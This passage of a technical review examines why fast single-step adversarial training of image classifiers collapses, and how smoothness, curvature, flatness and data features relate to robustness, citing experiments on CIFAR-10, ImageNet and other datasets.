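Local linearity declines before robustness collapses, which is consistent with nonlinearity causing the collapse, although a common cause could produce the same order. In an FGSM run by Teymourian and colleagues, gradient alignment began to drop around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated about 50 batches later. Pan tracked the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found to correlate closely with gradient alignment. This cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell.

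Pan also examined why training doesn't undo the damage, using a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the current weights. In one run, the current weights fell from 44% to 11% accuracy under ten-step PGD within 100 batches, while their accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% under PGD. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its initial value. The FGSM training loss therefore does little to push the weights back. A linearity penalty probably would, because it rises as the loss becomes less locally linear.

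Other researchers have looked for the cause in the data. In *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but it is caused by features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2024) induced the collapse by adding features to the training images. These features help predict the label, but small perturbations can alter them. Since changing the data can set off the collapse, nonlinearity can't be the whole explanation.

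The two accounts are compatible. Suppose a faint pattern identifies the class, but an FGSM step can erase it. If the network's loss is locally linear, FGSM keeps removing the pattern from the training images, so learning it helps little. If the loss bends so that FGSM moves in a useless direction, the pattern survives and the network can use it to lower the training loss. The features would then explain why training favors nonlinearity, which in turn makes the attack fail. A linearity penalty could prevent the collapse by keeping the loss from bending this way, even though the features remain in the data.

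*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the perturbation instead. It compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. The comparison is plausible because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images.

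Single-step adversarial training may not need high local linearity. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found that, in a simple network, high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but was not necessary. This is consistent with the fact that FGSM can still find the worst perturbation when the loss is curved, provided that no derivative changes sign.

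### Preventing the collapse without a linearity penalty

Several methods prevent the collapse by adding noise or changing the attack step. Their success would be evidence against the linearity explanation only if the network stayed robust even though the loss became strongly nonlinear.

The simplest of them starts FGSM from a random point within the radius. Wong, Rice and Kolter, who introduced it in 2020, suggested that it works by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the permitted region, where each input value changes by the full ε. The resulting networks were about as robust as those trained with ordinary PGD (50.64% against 50.48%), so robustness didn't depend on variety inside the region.

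They argue instead that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the average ℓ2 length is about 0.89 times that of a full FGSM perturbation. The error of a linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the length, so this cuts the error by about a fifth. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 should work about as well as the random start. With early stopping, the reduced step gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. The random start therefore seems to work by making the linear prediction more accurate. It also fails when ε grows. Without early stopping, accuracy was 0% from 10/255 upwards.

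N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise, reached 20.59% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with a short training schedule, more than GradAlign or ELLE. A linearity penalty is therefore not always the best way to prevent the collapse. But the noise wasn't enough at 26/255, where a wide residual network reached only 3.31% accuracy with N-FGSM and 12.22% when Abad Rocamora and colleagues added ELLE-A.

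Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use neither noise nor a penalty. They noticed that the collapse typically occurs in training with an ℓ∞ limit and not with an ℓ2 limit, so they replaced the FGSM step with one that lies between the two:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p approaches infinity, q approaches 1 and the formula becomes FGSM, which moves every input coordinate by ε however small its derivative is. At p = 2, the step points along the gradient. Values of p in between produce smaller moves in coordinates with small derivatives, which are the most likely to change sign nearby.

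Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few inputs. They measure this with

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

which is 1 if only one of the d inputs has a nonzero derivative and d if all the derivatives have the same size. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d), so concentration makes FGSM point away from the gradient. PR₁ dropped sharply when the collapse began. Their method therefore chooses p separately for each picture and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. It prevented the collapse in all their tests, including runs of 200 epochs.

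The method may still depend on linearity, because lowering p also shortens the step. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 length at p = 16 is at most 61% of FGSM's, a larger reduction than the one that rescued plain FGSM at 8/255. Normalized curvature also appears in the analysis. For ℓ2 attacks, Mehouachi and Jabari prove that repeatedly recomputing the perturbation converges if

2ε‖H‖ / ‖g‖ < 1

The left side is twice the radius times the normalized curvature. The condition is much stricter than necessary in practice. At a radius of 0.1, normalized curvature must be below 5 to satisfy it, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network described earlier averaged 64.

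On ImageNet at 6/255, the new step gave a ResNet-50 19.79% robust accuracy, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, using the same architecture and radius, had found nearly the reverse for the last two methods, with 0.1% for the random start and 20.6% for plain FGSM. Whether a run collapses evidently depends on details of the training, so comparing methods on one run each can be misleading.

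### Using curvature to choose the attack

SORA, the 2026 method by Teymourian and colleagues, measures curvature to adjust the attack. They first tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. The network had fitted particular step sizes, and the loss curved sharply even along the direction used in training.

To find a better step, let p = sign(g). A step of size α along p changes the loss by approximately

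α‖g‖₁ + ½α² · pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is positive, the loss bends upwards and the largest permitted step is best. If it is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / (pᵀHp). SORA estimates the bend without computing H. Let g′ be the input gradient after a step of size α₀, which is approximately g + α₀Hp. Substituting gives

α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply g′, so the estimate adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues fix α₀ at 0.02, average the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ over earlier batches and cap the step at 2ε, about 0.063. A ratio of 0.9 gives a step of 0.2, which the cap reduces to 0.063, while a ratio of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04. Each input then moves by a random amount between zero and α*.

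On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest step for nearly the whole run, so the loss had stayed fairly linear without a penalty. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. Removing the curvature-based step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, which is good evidence that curvature matters to the collapse. According to the derivation, the full step remains optimal when the loss bends upward along the FGSM direction and overshoots only when it bends downward, but GradAlign, CURE and ELLE penalise both kinds of bend.

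### Bounding the loss through the scores

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the attack and change the loss that training minimises. Let Δz be the change in the class scores that a perturbation δ causes, p the vector of probabilities at the clean picture and y the vector with 1 for the true class. Cross-entropy has a curvature of at most ½ with respect to the scores, so

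L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δz·(p − y) + ¼‖Δz‖²

Training on the right-hand side of the bound penalises any large change in the scores, including one that makes the perturbed picture easier to classify. Suppose the clean loss is 0.1 and the FGSM perturbation raises the true class's score by 4. The loss on the perturbed picture is then close to zero, so ordinary FGSM training has almost nothing to correct. The bound is 0.1 − 0.38 + 4, or about 3.7, so training on it discourages the change.

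The bound is quadratic in the scores rather than the input, and it doesn't include the input Hessian. But when You and Lee measured the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it was generally smaller in networks trained with the bound. Lower input curvature can thus be a by-product of keeping the scores steady. Adding the bound raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM, from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign, and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD training, but reduced clean accuracy somewhat in each case.

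However, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 43.34% to 38.48% with the random-start version of FGSM. You and Lee attribute this to the method's poor perturbations, since the bound controls the scores only at the point the attack finds. Clean accuracy also fell, by 13 points. You and Lee kept the best checkpoint from each run, so if training collapsed early, the best checkpoint would be a half-trained network, which would also explain both drops.

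Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. Combined with penalties on the difference between the scores for clean and perturbed images, the reset gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.99% for GradAlign, 47.77% for N-FGSM and 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights. But the reset failed with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights lost their robustness too.

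## What does smoothing the loss leave unexplained?

On CIFAR-10, the LLR network that Qin and colleagues trained was about 36 points less accurate under their strongest attack than on clean images, and adversarial training left a gap of about the same size. If a smooth loss makes a network robust, we need to explain why the attack still fools the network on more than a third of the images. The loss may be smooth around the training images but not around new ones.

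### Smooth on training pictures, steep on new ones

Srinivas and colleagues compared the geometry of four of their networks on training and test images. In all four, the average gradient and the average Hessian were more than ten times larger on test images. Normalized curvature, however, differed by less than 3% in the ordinary and gradient-penalised networks and by at most about 15% in the low-curvature ones. Srinivas and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

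The two-class linear score suggests a possible explanation for the gap between training and test pictures. Its loss has a gradient of length (1 − p)‖w‖ and a curvature of p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability given to the correct class. Suppose p is 0.999 on a training picture and 0.98 on a test picture. The gradient and the curvature are then both about 20 times larger on the test picture, but their ratio, p‖w‖, is only 2% smaller. A network that is merely less confident on new pictures would therefore produce almost exactly the pattern that Srinivas and colleagues found. If this is the explanation, the gap is mostly ordinary overfitting, and the scores themselves need not be more curved around new pictures.

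The gap between test and training gradients still limits what a penalty can achieve. Training can drive the gradient at a training image close to zero by making the network extremely confident there, but this does not reduce the gradient at unseen images. With the gradient penalty, the ratio of test to training gradients stayed about the same as in the ordinary network.

### Is there a smooth classifier to find?

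*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether some pictures with different labels, such as cats and dogs, look too alike for any smooth function to label them accurately. For each picture, Yang and colleagues found the closest training picture with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such ℓ∞ distance was 0.212 between training pictures and 0.220 from a test picture to a training picture. A distance of 0.212 is 54 of the 255 brightness steps, while the usual attack changes each pixel value by eight. SVHN's classes were at least 0.094 apart after they removed three bad examples out of 73,257.

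They then proved that separated classes always allow a smooth, accurate and robust classifier. Suppose that pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible picture of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest value. On a picture of a cat, the value for "cat" is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the picture by less than r changes each value by less than 1, because a distance can't change by more than the picture moves. The value for "cat" therefore stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label survives.

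Nobody can build this classifier for photographs, because it requires every possible picture of a cat. Separation also doesn't guarantee that a new cat is closer to the known cats than to the known dogs. The proof therefore shows that a smooth, accurate classifier exists, but not that training can find one from a limited number of pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. That fits the leading CIFAR-10 network's use of 300 million synthetic images.

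Yang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with ten-step PGD within a radius of about 8/255. They measured each network's sensitivity on test images as the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size within that radius.

| Training | Clean accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, test pictures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
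| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| LLR | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

Adversarial training made the network robust on 93% of the training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures, so most of its shortfall comes from poor generalization. The gradient-penalised network, by contrast, did nearly as badly on training pictures as on new ones. It was almost as insensitive as the adversarially trained network but half as robust. Low sensitivity protects a picture only if the true class outscores the others by a large enough margin, and the penalty may have reduced that margin along with the sensitivity. The LLR result is weaker evidence about the method, since Qin and colleagues obtained more than twice that robust accuracy with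 it.

Poor generalization is compatible with the geometric explanation, because the explanation concerns the loss around the attacked image, whether or not the model trained on that image. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off random units during training, supports this view. With TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and cut sensitivity from 13.1 to 8.1. With adversarial training, dropout lowered robust accuracy from 43.51% to 43.07% and increased sensitivity from 26.2 to 31.6. In both cases, robustness and smoothness on test images changed in the same direction.

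### Flatness in weight space

Some researchers hope that flatness with respect to the weights will make robustness carry over to new images. Stutz and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of adversarially trained networks, by up to half the norm of each layer's weights, and recomputed the attack each time. Networks whose adversarial loss rose little tended to be more robust on test images, and this flatness declined as robust overfitting began. However, they measured the loss on attacked images, and they warn that flatness of the loss on clean images can't be expected to predict robustness.

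Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, cite evidence that flatness alone predicts robust generalization poorly. They combine it with the size of the weights:

Σₖ √(‖Wₖ‖_F² · Tr(Hₖ))

Here Wₖ holds the weights of layer k, and Tr(Hₖ) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each of those weights. Doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's leaves the predictions unchanged. The index also stays the same, because the first layer's squared weights grow fourfold while its curvature falls to a quarter, and the reverse happens in the next layer.

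Neither result shows how flatness in weight space could protect a picture. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a connection through the network's last layer. Let φ be the features that the earlier layers compute from a picture, w the last layer's weights and ŷ the predicted probabilities. Walter and colleagues measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by

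κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

which is the squared size of the last layer's weights times the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to them. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a perturbation of length t changes the features by at most Bt, and that φ has length at least r. The perturbed features can then be written as φ + ΔAφ, where A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) and Δ is at most Bt/r.
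2. The last layer is linear, so w(φ + ΔAφ) = (w + ΔwA)φ. Changing the picture has the same effect on the loss as changing the weights by ΔwA.
3. A Taylor expansion in the weights limits the change in the loss to Δ‖w‖ times the length of the weight gradient, plus ½Δ²κ, plus a remainder of third order.
4. At a minimum, the gradient term vanishes. With k classes and m features, the loss then rises by at most (B²κ/2r²)t² + (kmB⁶/24r³)t³.

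Flattening the loss shrinks the t² term but not the t³ term, so the guaranteed radius stops growing however flat the loss becomes. With ten classes, 512 features, B = r = 1 and a permitted rise of 0.69, the bound guarantees a radius of only 0.15 even when κ = 0, for pictures scaled to length at most 1. If the features respond ten times as strongly to the picture, the radius drops to 0.0015. Walter and colleagues mean this when they say that flatness implies local but not global robustness. They don't intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

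The fourth step also restricts the result to images that the network fits almost perfectly. The gradient of the average training loss is zero at a minimum of that loss, but the gradient for a single image has length ‖ŷ − y‖ · ‖φ‖, which is zero only when the prediction is certain and correct. The gradient term is usually nonzero on a new image, and it matters most at small radii.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

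Walter and colleagues varied flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights in a trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. They then followed the loss along a weak ℓ2 attack of radius 0.025. Larger factors made the loss flatter around the images, and with the largest factors it hardly rose during most attacks. In one example, the loss rose from the first step at a factor of 0.5, but at a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply.

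In the earlier linear example with a lead of 5, multiplying the weights by ten cuts the loss curvature at the picture from 0.0066 to about 10⁻²⁰ but raises it at the boundary from 0.25 to 25. The loss becomes flatter around the picture and steeper near the boundary, but the picture stays exactly the same distance from an error.

Walter and colleagues also tracked κ during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. It rose and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. This can happen because the formula for κ contains the predicted probabilities but not the true label. With two classes, Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) is 0.02 when the true class has probability 0.99, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.02 again when the true class has probability 0.01. Adversarial examples therefore often end up in broad, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the Uncanny Valley. The matrix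 diag(p) − ppᵀ in the formula for the input Hessian also vanishes there, so in a ReLU network the curvature with respect to the picture disappears.

These findings count against flatness measured at a single point, but much less against flatness over the whole attack radius. A sharp rise in the loss inside that radius, for example, produces a large LLR penalty. If the loss is low at the picture and stays low out to ε, no allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification. The loss must rise somewhere between a cat and a dog, but on CIFAR-10 it can do so outside the attack radius of both pictures. Two neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 take up only 16 of the 54 brightness steps that Yang and colleagues found between the closest pictures of different classes.

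### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation. Some features are useful but fragile, so an attacker can reverse their correlation with changes people don't notice. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of fragile features, since they raise accuracy.

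In their key experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong. They perturbed each training picture, for example a dog, slightly until an ordinary network classified it as another class, such as "cat", and then relabelled it as that class. They trained a new network in the ordinary way on the whole relabelled set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet classes.

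| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the bottom row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would misclassify the dogs in the test set as cats. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns that the perturbations added, and those patterns also help to classify ordinary pictures.

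In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training pictures. For each one, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until its last-layer features in an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. A network trained on the resulting pictures was substantially robust, even though its training used neither an attack nor a smoothness penalty. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had almost no robustness. How the loss is trained therefore does not fully explain robustness, although the robust features came from a network that adversarial training had already made smooth.

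Fragile features don't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist. Other researchers dispute what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose, rather than to quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural features.

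### Are fragile features just steep directions?

A simple model by Ilyas and colleagues connects the two explanations. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, and the best classifier is linear, so its score has no curvature. Suppose each input has two features. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. The second is the better predictor because it varies so little, but an adversary who can change it by 0.1 can move both averages to zero, so that it no longer separates the classes.

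The best classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. The average picture then lies only 0.12 from the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for small enough radii, adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations leaves the means alone but replaces each variance v with

½v + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the attack radius grows. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, and the average picture lies 0.77 from the boundary. Accuracy on clean inputs drops from 98.7% to 86.4%. The slope of the score has fallen from 40 to 1.2.

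In this model, giving up the fragile feature is the same change as making the score less steep. A gradient penalty would push the weights in the same direction and reduce clean accuracy for the same reason. The features account then explains which directions are steep and why training makes them steep, and the geometric account explains how an attacker uses the steepness.

### Changing the direction of the gradient

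*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* tests a more direct constraint on the features. In robust networks, the pixels that most affect a class score tend to lie on the edges of objects. The correlation between the logarithm of that effect and the logarithm of edge strength was +0.56 in the adversarially trained Swin-B and −0.45 in the ordinary one. To test whether this pattern produces robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added a penalty that rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of a class score and a map of the picture's edges. They drew the class at random for each picture, favouring classes to which the network gave high probabilities.

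The penalty aligns the gradient with edges in the image. Like GradAlign, it constrains the gradient's direction but not its size. On ImageNet, the network trained with this penalty reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is over 60% of the robust accuracy from adversarial training.

This doesn't rule out a geometric explanation, because the penalty doesn't keep the gradient's size fixed and may even reduce it. An attacker has to change one class's lead over another, and the gradient of that lead is the difference between the two classes' gradients. If both gradients point along the same edge map, they partly cancel. If they are also equal in length, they cancel completely and the lead has zero gradient.

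Two variants also show that a gradient's resemblance to edges is not enough for robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the gradient of the loss itself, training made no progress. When they aligned only the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel, the match with edges improved but the network did not become robust. It had learned a shortcut in which the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels. These flips make the gradient rough across the image, which is different from curvature of the loss, but they show that the useful constraint involved more than which pixels the network is sensitive to.

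Smoothing changes which features a network uses. The gradient-penalised Swin-B had the same +0.56 correlation with edges as the adversarially trained one, although its penalty has no term for edges. Perturbations that fooled the CURE network on SVHN had also begun to resemble digits. It is unclear whether this change causes the robustness or only accompanies it, because no experiment here smooths the loss while holding the features fixed.

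Perturbations computed on one network often fool another, even when the two have different designs and were trained on different samples. This is difficult to explain by geometry alone, because a steep or curved loss makes each network vulnerable but gives no reason for separately trained networks to be vulnerable in the same directions. Shared features do explain this overlap. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled pictures.

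### Smoothness may need more parameters

Even if smoothness is the right goal, an ordinary network may be too small to achieve it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit n noisy examples with d inputs each. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the function anywhere. If a model with p parameters fits the training labels to within less than their noise level, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

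Lipschitz constant ≥ (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and η is how far the training error falls below it. About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. Such a function can't often be near both values, so the chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be about as large as nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

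For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Because of the square root, halving the lowest possible Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. But the relevant dimension is probably much smaller than the number of input values, since photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They called such estimates highly speculative, and the billion-parameter network mentioned earlier has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy.

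For smoothness penalties on ordinary networks, the law predicts that a strong penalty must either worsen the fit to the training labels or leave the function steep somewhere. The fall in clean accuracy under CURE is consistent with a worse fit. CURE's higher robustness on a larger network is consistent with the predicted benefit of size, though the two runs also used different penalty weights. Remaining steepness is harder to detect. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with a tiny average squared gradient even though its steepest slope is large. CURE, LLR and gradient penalties all average over training images, so a low penalty doesn't show that the network is smooth everywhere.

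The law is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a robust classifier needs smooth scores only near real pictures and the law doesn't apply if the labels contain no noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) adds that for data without the isoperimetry property, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

Having enough parameters wouldn't remove the gap between training and test pictures either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved that for squared error and an attack radius ρ, the average loss under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

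σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

where R is the training error without an attack. Suppose σ² is 0.04, R is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.05. The gap is then at least 0.0175. If a smoother function fits equally well and has an Lρ of 0.01, the guaranteed gap grows to 0.028, because the training loss under attack falls while no function can predict the noise in new labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest avoiding the problem by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they point out that early stopping had already improved robustness in experiments.
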